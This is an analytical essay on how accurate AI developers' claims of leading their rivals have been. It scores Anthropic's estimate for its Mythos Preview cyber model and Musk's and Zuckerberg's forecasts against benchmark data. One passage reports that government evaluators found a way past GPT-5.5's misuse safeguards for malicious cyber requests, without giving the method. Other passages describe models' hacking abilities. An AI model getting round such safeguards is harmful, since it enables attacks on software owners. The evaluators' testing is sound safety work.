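# How reliable are AI developers' own estimates of their lead over competitors?

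## What a lead is and how a claim about it can be checked

AI developers often say how far ahead of their competitors they are, usually in months. A lead is the time between one developer reaching a given capability and a named rival reaching it. The same interval is the rival's lag. A lead claim is a developer's statement about how large its lead is or how long it will last. People cite lead claims when arguing for racing, for pausing, and for spending a few months on safety before the next release.

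The figure matters because people act on it. A developer that thinks it is well ahead may slow down, and one that thinks it is behind may hurry. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state chooses a level of safety, and more safety lowers its performance in the race. The winner then uses the technology, and the higher the winner's level of safety, the lower the chance of a disaster. Telling the two states each other's true capabilities can raise or lower the risk. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but both cut safety drastically to win if they learn that they are close. On balance, the race in the model is safer when the states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except where a small edge in performance nearly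 settles who wins. The paper's historical example is the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for it had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from Situational Awareness on the contest over superintelligent AI, argues that every month of lead will matter for safety and that a tight race is the most dangerous situation. Some companies' safety policies now also depend on a lead. Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) objects that AI competition has no finish line, so nobody can win it in any lasting sense. This objection challenges what people think a lead is worth. A lead can still exist without a finish line, but measuring it requires naming a capability and finding out when each side reached it.

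Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, a definition close to the one in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The released frontier is the set of best models that outsiders can use or test at a given date. The internal frontier is the set of best models that developers have built, released or not. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and controls access. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models, and a capability index combines many benchmarks into one score.

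### What "six months ahead" leaves open

The size of a lead can depend a good deal on which capability is measured, so a company's announcement that it is six months ahead is incomplete unless it specifies the capability. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes the widely used Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of Epoch AI's findings, reports that the open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on the ECI between January and May 2026. In September, they lagged by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October. The dates differ, so some of the difference between these estimates may be a real change over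 time.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, offers a cleaner comparison because it found different lags for the same model on two kinds of hacking test. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry an attack through dozens of steps, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

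Differences between developers in particular abilities may well persist. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used data from LM Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. They found that developers improve most in the categories where they trail and that the top of the leaderboard grows more crowded, but that developers keep advantages in particular categories. A company that is level with its rivals overall may therefore still lead in something, and if its claim doesn't name the ability, it can choose whichever one it leads in.

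A claim about a lead also needs to name the rival. On October 23, 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the ECI, so neither company led the other by that measure, though both led many others. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated, as of December 3, how far back one had to go to find a closed model that scored the same as the best open-weight models. The gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. A lead over "the open-weight models" could therefore mean about three months or about six, depending on which model is the rival.

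The size of a lead also depends on whether the comparison uses internal or released models. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before it released GPT-4 (*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). If a rival had finished an equal model later and released it immediately, comparing release dates would have hidden up to six months of OpenAI's lead. The gap between the best internal and the best released models may also widen. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in the same interview study, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release.

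Even a public release can have two dates. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that customers could use the model through Moonshot's service from October 23, with the weights promised by November 4. Raschka uses the date the weights came out and gets a lag of 64 days, but using the first day of paid access would give 52.

Finally, a developer may state its lead in points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from the same voting site for March 2026: Anthropic 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. These ratings use the Elo scale from chess. Under the usual Elo formula, the 22-point gap between first and fourth means that the leader wins about 53 in 100 votes between the two. That is a small edge, and it doesn't show how many months ahead the leader is. Points also don't convert into months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI estimates that the average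 four-month lag of open-weight models came to eight ECI points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. Any method of converting scores into months therefore adds errors of its own.

### Present size, future duration and product dates

People who talk about a lead may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

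One question is how large the lead is now, measured by how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. Anyone with scores and their dates can answer it, at least for released models.

Another question is how long the lead will last, or when the rival will reach the leader's current level. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses two models to show how this differs from measuring a past gap. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which passed several of the same score thresholds, 4.3 months later, on January 20, 2025. In January, that interval measured how far behind the best open-weight model had been. It was also the correct answer to how long OpenAI's lead would last when o1-preview came out, but nobody could have calculated it then. For that reason, the post estimates only past gaps, though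 it grants that how long a lead will last is often the more interesting question.

The length of past leads is an unreliable guide to how long the next one will last. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

The remaining claim is a date for the company's own next product. Moonshot, for example, promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4, and kept that promise. Such a promise doesn't mention a rival, so it is not a lead claim, though companies and reporters often conflate the two. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported Elon Musk's forecast for his company xAI under the headline *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk*. The forecast gives a deadline for matching rivals, which an outsider can check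 after choosing a test. It gives no date or unit of capability for the leap that follows.

### How missed dates change a lead

Product dates still bear on leads, because a lead is a difference between two dates:

lead = rival's arrival date − own arrival date

A forecast of a lead contains a forecast of each date, whether or not the speaker gives them. Call the delay between a forecast date and the real one a slip. Put the real dates in place of the forecast ones and the result is:

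realised lead = claimed lead + rival's slip − own slip

Take an invented company that expects to reach some capability in month 6 and expects its rival there in month 18. It claims a lead of 12 months. Its own work runs 9 months late, so it arrives in month 15. The rival runs 2 months later than the company expected and arrives in month 20. The realised lead is 12 + 2 − 9 = 5 months. Other slips give quite different results from the same claim:

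| Claimed lead (months) | Own slip | Rival's slip | Realised lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| 12 | 0 | −8 | 4 |
| 12 | 9 | −5 | −2 |

A negative slip means that the rival arrived sooner than the company expected, and a negative lead means that the rival got there first.

A company that has often missed its own dates has a known weakness in one of the two forecasts behind its lead claim, so such records are worth collecting, in AI and in older industries. But they are only indirect evidence of whether the claim is accurate. In the second row of the table, the company misses its date by nine months, yet its lead claim is exactly right because the rival is just as late. In the third row, the company is on time but loses two-thirds of its lead. The rival's slip is measured from the date the company expected for the rival, which may have little connection to the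 rival's published schedule. People who claim a lead seldom disclose that date, and without it an outsider can calculate the total error in the lead but not how much of it came from each slip.

If a company already has the capability, its own slip is zero. Any error in a statement such as "nobody will match this for a year" therefore comes from the forecast of the rival. Past delays to the company's own products are not part of that error, though they may be weak evidence that its managers are generally optimistic.

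The error in the lead also depends on how closely the two slips are correlated. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the two slips and ρ is the correlation between them, the typical error in the lead is √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂). With six months for each slip and no correlation, the error is about 8.5 months, larger than for either forecast alone. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to about 3.8 months. There is some reason to expect a correlation in AI. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release of o1 by itself showed competitors that its approach worked, and that they redirected their efforts accordingly. If so, a delay at the leading company would also delay its followers, and a missed date would shorten the lead by less than the formula alone suggests.

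### Five facts to establish about a claim

Checking a lead claim means establishing who made it, when, to whom, what would count as the rival catching up, and what happened.

The speaker matters because people have access to different information. A chief executive knows the company's unreleased models but mostly has to guess at the rival's, while an outside analyst sees neither. The date determines when the claim can be checked. If someone says in March that a lead will last six months, the time to check is September, even if the company describes its position differently by then. The audience suggests what the speaker stood to gain, since investors, customers and legislators can each help a company in different ways if they believe it is ahead.

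Most disputes will be about what counts as catching up. The LessWrong post uses score thresholds, usually set every five percentage points on a benchmark. It measures the lag as the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. By that method, the lag in 2026 was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Someone who picks the benchmark afterwards can therefore nearly double or halve the lead. It is fairer to use the capability that the speaker named or, failing that, the closest test that existed when the claim was made. The post also acknowledges that the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than most to have scored well partly by luck, so a rival that barely crosses one is only weak evidence that it has caught up.

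The usable date for when a rival caught up is normally the date of the first public evidence that it had the capability. The rival may have had it earlier in private, so counting from the claimant's own unreleased model makes the lead look longer than it was. If the rival has not caught up yet, only a minimum lead can be measured. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 368 on the index that Raschka used, and the best open-weight model stood at 337. The minimum lead over open-weight models is then the time since a closed model first reached 368, and a prediction of a longer lead can't be judged yet. A claim counts as uncheckable rather than false if the speaker named no rival and no capability and the context doesn't supply them.

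## Anthropic's April 2026 estimate of its lead in cyber capability

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests new models for dangerous abilities, told the news site Axios that other AI companies would release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months. Axios' *AI+* newsletter (2026) published the estimate on April 8.

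Anthropic's estimate is easier to check than most claims of a lead because it has a named speaker, a date, a range of six to 18 months, and a particular model as the standard. Counted from April 7, 2026, the range runs from October 7, 2026, to October 7, 2027. Anthropic already had the model, so any error came from its forecast of its rivals' progress. Axios's paraphrase uses the vague terms "similar" and "other AI companies", which don't specify how close a rival had to come or how many rivals had to do it.

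The estimate also had a practical use. Anthropic let more than 40 organisations use Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source software for vulnerabilities, and offered up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic's lead was roughly how long these organisations had to fix the vulnerabilities they found before outsiders had a comparable tool.

There were already reasons that day to expect a shorter lead. In the same issue, Axios reported, citing a source familiar with the plans, that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, also for a small set of companies. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as reporting "similar results to Anthropic" with his company's own coding model. Past leads had also been shorter than Graham's lowest figure of six months, which was nearly twice as long as o1's lead on the ECI, the longest since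 GPT-4's. A lead in one ability can last longer than a lead in general ability, but proposing a minimum of six months required a reason to expect that here, and Axios's report doesn't include one.

### GPT-5.5 in the same tests

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than three weeks after the Mythos announcement, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. On April 30, AISI published results for GPT-5.5 that looked much like those for Mythos Preview.

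AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests on short hacking puzzles and a simulated company network. The attack on the network has 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6.

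The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on the hardest puzzles and Mythos Preview 68.6%. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, succeeded 52.4% of the time on the same puzzles, so OpenAI gained 19 percentage points in a single release. GPT-5.5 also finished the network simulation in 2 of 10 attempts.

None of this shows which model was better. The Decoder notes that the difference on the puzzles is within the margin of error. AISI averages five runs per task, and all four expert-level scores in The Decoder's article are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, or 105 attempts per model. If that is the right number, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. The observed difference is under three percentage points, while a rough calculation that treats every attempt as independent gives a 95% margin of about 12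 points either way. AISI had also scored Mythos Preview at 73% earlier in April, which differs from its later score for the model by more than GPT-5.5's score does.

Ten attempts at the network simulation are even weaker evidence. With 2 successes in 10, the 95% interval for a model's true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. With 3, it runs from about 7% to 65%. If two models both had a true success rate of 25%, ten attempts each would still give them different totals about 80% of the time. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, the weaker model would match or beat the stronger one about 40% of the time. Detecting a difference of that size with reasonable reliability would take nearly 300 attempts per model.

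The same uncertainty also means that the tests can't prove the two models are equal. One could have been twice as likely as the other to finish the simulation, and ten attempts might easily not have revealed the difference. The tests do show that OpenAI had a model of broadly similar ability within three weeks, about a tenth of the shortest time Graham gave. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described the head start promised to defenders as "disappearing faster than expected".

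### Two versions of Mythos Preview

The best evidence for Anthropic's estimate came later, in May, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI had first tested. The newer version finished the network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 had now finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version also finished a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had finished that simulation.

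The newer version's six successes against the older version's three are weak evidence on their own, since two equally good models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. Including the second simulation, where the newer version succeeded three times and the older version never did, lowers that probability to roughly one in twenty. The newer version was probably better, though AISI's attempts alone don't prove it.

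GPT-5.5 matched an earlier checkpoint of Mythos. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic had given its partners the newer version on April 7, so someone defending Graham could fairly say that OpenAI had not yet caught up with the model he was talking about.

It is less clear when OpenAI caught up with that version. By October 23 it had released GPT-6 Astra, which was far more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the model, tested with its cyber safeguards off, got through a much better protected network in every completed run. OpenAI may well have caught up earlier. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from July and updated in August, mentions two publicly released closed models that finished the original simulation in 6 and 7 of 10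 attempts. One of these may be Anthropic's, since it released Mythos 5 in June. If either was OpenAI's, the lead was under five months even by the stricter standard. If neither was, the lead could have been as long as six and a half months.

### Seven months ahead of trend

In a review published in June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw that somebody has already described to it. Epoch AI drew a straight trend line through the scores since early 2025 and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of it, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

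Seven months looks close to Graham's figure, but it measures something else:

months ahead of trend = date when the trend line reaches the model's score − the model's release date

The trend line reaches Mythos Preview's score in early November 2026, seven months after the model's release, and GPT-5.5's score in late July. The two scores are therefore about three and a half months of ordinary progress apart, but this gap is very uncertain because the two intervals overlap.

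A lead depends on when a particular rival reaches the same score, but the trend line shows only how fast the best models had been improving before the jump. If another company makes a similar jump in the same month, both are far above the trend without either having a large lead over the other. Something like this happened in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both landed well above the trend AISI had estimated in February, in which the length of hacking task a model could complete doubled every 4.7 months. The Decoder reports that AISI explained the results by describing cyber skill as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Every leading company was working on those, so Anthropic had little reason to think it would be the only one with the skill for long.

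A company that judges a new model against its own earlier ones can also mistake catching up for a lead. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a 2026 analysis of Anthropic's published figures, estimates that overall ability rose about eight points on Anthropic's internal capability index in the two months from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, a gain that had previously taken Anthropic roughly six months. But Ramez Naam, whose analysis thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* summarises, found that the jump was an acceleration only against Anthropic's own trend, not when compared with models from other companies. A lead of six months or more would have seemed a natural estimate if Graham's team was looking mainly at Anthropic's own trend, though nothing he told Axios confirms that it was.

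Easy tests, by contrast, made the two models look closer than they were. Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest puzzles on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and also on the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could generate. A test can't separate two models that both score near the maximum. Epoch AI thinks this, together with the mix-up over versions, explains why many people saw no difference between them. Its own index includes newer and harder benchmarks, on which a clear gap appeared.

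That gap concerns exploiting flaws. Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding them. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited open-source software, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. If "similar powers" meant the ability to find flaws, some rivals may have had it before Graham spoke.

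### Google and the open-weight models

Google is the hardest rival to assess. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) presented a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it called competitive with much larger models on a public benchmark when an agent could call it up to five times per report. The rivals' scores in that comparison were self-reported, and Epoch AI considers the benchmark nearly saturated, with Mythos Preview close to the top. The result therefore can't show when Google caught up, and no public test has compared a Google model with Mythos Preview on the AISI simulations. On a harder benchmark in Epoch AI's review, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs and the older Gemini 3 Pro completed none.

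Overall ability provides a rough check on Anthropic's estimate. Mantell and Stewart noted that by October 23, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, level with Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5.1. Mythos Preview had scored about 161 on Anthropic's internal version of the index. The two scales don't match exactly, but Google had probably passed Mythos Preview in general ability within six and a half months of the announcement.

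The dates are better for open-weight models. In July, the UK and US institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the original network simulation. It finished in one of ten attempts and completed 17 steps on average, compared with 22 for the early version of Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 was also well behind the leading American models at writing exploits. AISI had warned that month that the usual lag of open-weight models might not hold after jumps as large as those of April.

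Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23. In December, AISI found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the original (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had presumably reached Mythos Preview's level as well. The model became available through Moonshot's service six and a half months after April 7, and its weights became available after about seven months.

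Another open-weight model may have arrived a little sooner. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 81% on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from Kimi's training data, and a version trained with that material scored 90.5%, so the company could have released a model with stronger hacking skills.

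The estimate does well or badly depending on who had to catch up:

| Who had to catch up | When | Months after April 7 | Estimate of 6–18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rival, with the early version | Late April (GPT-5.5) | About ½ | Far too long |
| First rival, with the version partners received | Late April to October 23 (OpenAI) | ½ to 6½ | Probably too long |
| A second rival | By October 23 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 6½ at most | About right, at the short end |
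| Google, in cyber tests | No public comparison | Unknown | Undecided |
| Google, in overall ability | Probably by October 23 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 6½ at most | Right or too long |
| Open-weight models anyone can download | Early November (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | About 7 | Right, at the short end |

The kind of release matters too. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could use GPT-5.5, while Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview to its partners. If the lead is measured by general release, OpenAI was ahead. The public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, but AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a method that got past them on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and AISI couldn't confirm how well the final version worked.

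No row in the table supports the upper end of the range. Rivals that still haven't matched Mythos Preview could do so as late as October 2027 and be within Graham's range, but a forecast that several companies would need a year or more already looks much too slow.

### A warning to defenders

The most sympathetic view of the estimate is that Graham gave the range to convey urgency rather than to boast, so it's a little unfair to grade it as a forecast. He told Axios that the security industry "needs to understand that these capabilities may come soon". He wanted people to fix their software, and for many of them six months would have been alarming enough. He may also have been reluctant to discuss a rival's unannounced product, whatever he had heard about it.

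A warning has to be right about how soon the threat could arrive. If defenders plan for six months and the threat arrives in three weeks, they are exposed for most of the six months, whereas preparing too early loses them only some money and sleep. A cautious estimate for this audience would have put the earliest arrival much sooner, perhaps at "any week now", and the report about OpenAI in the same newsletter would have justified it.

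Whatever Graham intended, the long range also suited Anthropic, because withholding a model gains little time if a rival is about to sell an equivalent. The Decoder suggested that the AISI results made Anthropic's restrictions look unnecessary, and mentioned critics who suspected the real reason was a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI later found that the version Anthropic withheld was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, which weakens the suggestion that the restrictions were unnecessary.

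Alex Stamos, chief product officer at the security firm Corridor, gave a good estimate for open-weight models. When he spoke to Platformer about the Mythos announcement, he said they would catch up in about six months (Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*), and they took between six and a half and seven. Open-weight models arguably matter most to defenders, because anyone can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the models. Unlike Stamos, Graham did not specify which models he meant, at least as Axios reported him.

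## How other lead claims by AI developers turned out

Graham's estimate is one forecast about one ability. Other people who run AI companies have made many claims about who is ahead, or soon will be, and some are now old enough to check. Judging them fairly requires knowing how long leads tend to last, because a promise to stay ahead for a year is bold only if leads usually end much sooner.

### How long leads have lasted

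In July 2026 Epoch AI calculated how long each model had led the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release on March 14, 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. None of them led for 100 days; OpenAI's o1 led for 98, its smaller o1-mini for 96, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 84.

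These figures are for individual models, but executives usually talk about companies. OpenAI led for 194 days, first with o1-mini and then with o1. In 2025 it held first place for even longer, 216 days by Epoch AI's scores. That lead began when o3 came out on April 16 and ended when Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, although no single OpenAI model stayed first for more than 61 days. Google then led for 23 days until OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and OpenAI still led when the data ended in June 2026. By then its margin over Anthropic was only 0.3 points, on an index where the 90% interval for a leading model is about 11 points wide.

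A company that promised to stay in first place for six months could therefore have been right more than once. But a lead in the sense of how long a rival takes to reach the same capability was much shorter. OpenAI stayed in front by releasing new models, while rivals reached the level of each earlier one within about two to three and a half months:

| OpenAI model | Released | ECI score | First rival to reach it | Days |
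|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |

GPT-5.5 Pro also nearly fits. OpenAI released it on April 23, 2026, and Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of it 47 days later.

This baseline is rough. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and it acknowledges that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several leads. It also uses release dates, so it misses any lead a company held in private. The leader can also differ between rankings. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Claude Opus 4.8 topped a leading ranking for about a week in mid-2026 before Claude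 Fable 5, another Anthropic model, overtook it. Neither had reached first place on the ECI by the end of June, though by October Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first.

### Twelve claims and their outcomes

The table below lists twelve claims from 2023 to 2026, most of which drew press coverage. The last column shows by how many months each claim was off, where the dates allow a calculation.

| Date | Speaker and claim | What would settle it | Outcome | Error |
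|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI: a small startup can't hope to compete at training foundation models | A newcomer with little money matching OpenAI | Newcomers did catch up, but not clearly small ones | Can't be scored |
| July 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta: Llama will be the industry's most advanced model from 2025 | First place on a broad index | Had not happened by August 2026 | At least 7 months late |
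| July 2025 | Elon Musk, xAI: Grok 4 is the smartest AI in the world | First place on a broad index | First on one index, level with the older o3 on another | 0 to 3 months |
| August 2025 | Musk: Grok 4 Heavy is smarter than GPT-5 | Scores for both on the same tests | Doubtful, since the standard Grok 4 scored lower | Unknown |
| Late 2025 | Altman: "code red" over competition from Google | OpenAI trailing Google on a broad index | Right, though OpenAI caught up within weeks | None |
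| January 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic: Chinese models never really caught up | A Chinese model level with the best American one | Right at the time | None |
| March 2026 | Musk: xAI will match its rivals this year | Equal scores on a broad index | Level with OpenAI in August, not with Anthropic | 4½ months early, or open |
| April 2026 | Scott Bessent, US Treasury Secretary (outsider): the US is three to six months ahead of China | The lag of the best Chinese model | About 4½ to 6 months | None |
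| July 2026 | Musk: Grok 4.5 is an "Opus-class" model | Scores close to Claude Opus | Two points below Opus 4.8 | Small |
| August 2026 | Musk: Grok 4.7 will exceed all current models | Beating the best model of that August | About level with it, by Musk's own account | At least 1 month |
| October 2026 | Moonshot: Kimi K3.1 Pro trails a DeepSeek model at exploiting software flaws | An outside test of both | None published | Unknown |
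| November 2026 | Musk: Grok 5 will pass Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months | Scores for both | Open until February 10, 2027 | – |

These twelve claims can't show how often developers are wrong. People remember and repeat failed claims more than routine ones that came true, and many other claims are too vague to score. Musk made half of these twelve, several of them about successive versions of the same product, so they aren't independent tests. Google DeepMind is missing because its claim about 3.5 Flash Cyber rests on a nearly saturated benchmark. To measure an error rate, someone would have to record claims as developers make them and later score the whole set. No such study seems to exist.

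### Musk's forecasts for Grok

Musk's claims are the easiest to follow because he makes them often and usually names the models. TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New 'Superhuman' Grok 4 AI Update* quotes him calling Grok 4 "the smartest AI in the world" at its launch in July 2025, and notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, agreed. On the ECI, however, Grok 4 scored 147.1, the same as o3, which OpenAI had released 84 days earlier. OpenAI's o3-pro was still in first place. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* mentions reports that Grok 4 made simple coding mistakes more often than Claude or Gemini, though other users thought it had different strengths.

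A month later OpenAI released GPT-5. Fox Business' *Musk jabs at OpenAI, says Grok 4 Heavy 'smarter 2 weeks ago'* reported Musk's response that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most advanced model, had been smarter two weeks earlier than GPT-5 was now. The standard Grok 4 scored 2.9 points below GPT-5 on the ECI, with a wide overlap between their intervals, but that doesn't refute a claim about Heavy. However, Grok 4.3 Beta, which xAI released eight months later, still scored about a point below GPT-5. That is a little surprising if xAI had been ahead in August.

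By March 2026 Musk was more candid about xAI's problems. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that he forecast xAI would match its rivals that year and, in the same week, posted that it "was not built right the first time around". The forecast turned out better than that post might suggest. On July 8 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, released Grok 4.5. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Musk called it "an Opus-class model" and expected to beat his competitors' largest models soon.

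The first of those statements was nearly right. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) ranked the new model behind only Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8, released six weeks earlier, had 56 points. "Soon" was nearly right too. On August 12, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, level with OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol, one point behind Fable 5 and two behind Claude Opus 5. Scores on this index are comparable only on the same date, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score had moved from 59 to 61 since July. But on that date xAI had matched one of its two main rivals, four and a half months before the end of the year.

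Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Musk then promised Grok 4.7 in three to four weeks and predicted that it would "exceed all current models". The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reported that he acknowledged Anthropic could soon release improved models, but said he would be surprised if any outperformed his.

On September 14 Musk gave a lower estimate. He said Grok 4.7 was roughly as capable as Opus 5.0, not the newer Opus 5.1, and that its handling of images and other media still needed fixing, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Opus 5 was the top model on the Artificial Analysis index when he made his forecast in August. By his own account, Grok 4.7 therefore matched August's best model instead of beating it, at least a month after Anthropic had reached that level. His forecast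 was about "all current models" in August, so the miss came from overestimating xAI's own model, not from Anthropic's later progress.

In the same exchange, Musk suggested that Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Fable, and that Grok 5 might surpass everything available. Then, on November 10, he conceded that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). That puts the predicted date between January 10 and February 10, 2027.

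Even if Musk's forecast came true, xAI wouldn't necessarily take the lead. Opus 5.5 was already available by October 23, so a Grok model that matched it within the forecast window would be at least 11 to 16 weeks behind Anthropic. Musk presented the forecast as overtaking a rival, but it also implies a lag for xAI that is fairly typical of the past two years.

### Meta and OpenAI

In an open letter in July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133.0 on the ECI, more than 11 points below the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Epoch AI's analysis of the frontier's trend, it also scored over three points below o1-mini, which OpenAI had released almost seven months earlier. Meta was therefore about seven months or more behind in the year Zuckerberg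 had expected it to take the lead.

Zuckerberg then overhauled Meta's AI effort, invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to lead the work. Muse Spark, a Meta model from April 2026, scored 154.6, a level GPT-5.2 Pro had reached four months earlier. Meta had closed much of the gap but hadn't taken the lead. In August a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the frontier labs, and Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By then, Zuckerberg's forecast was more than seven months overdue, even counting from the end of 2025.

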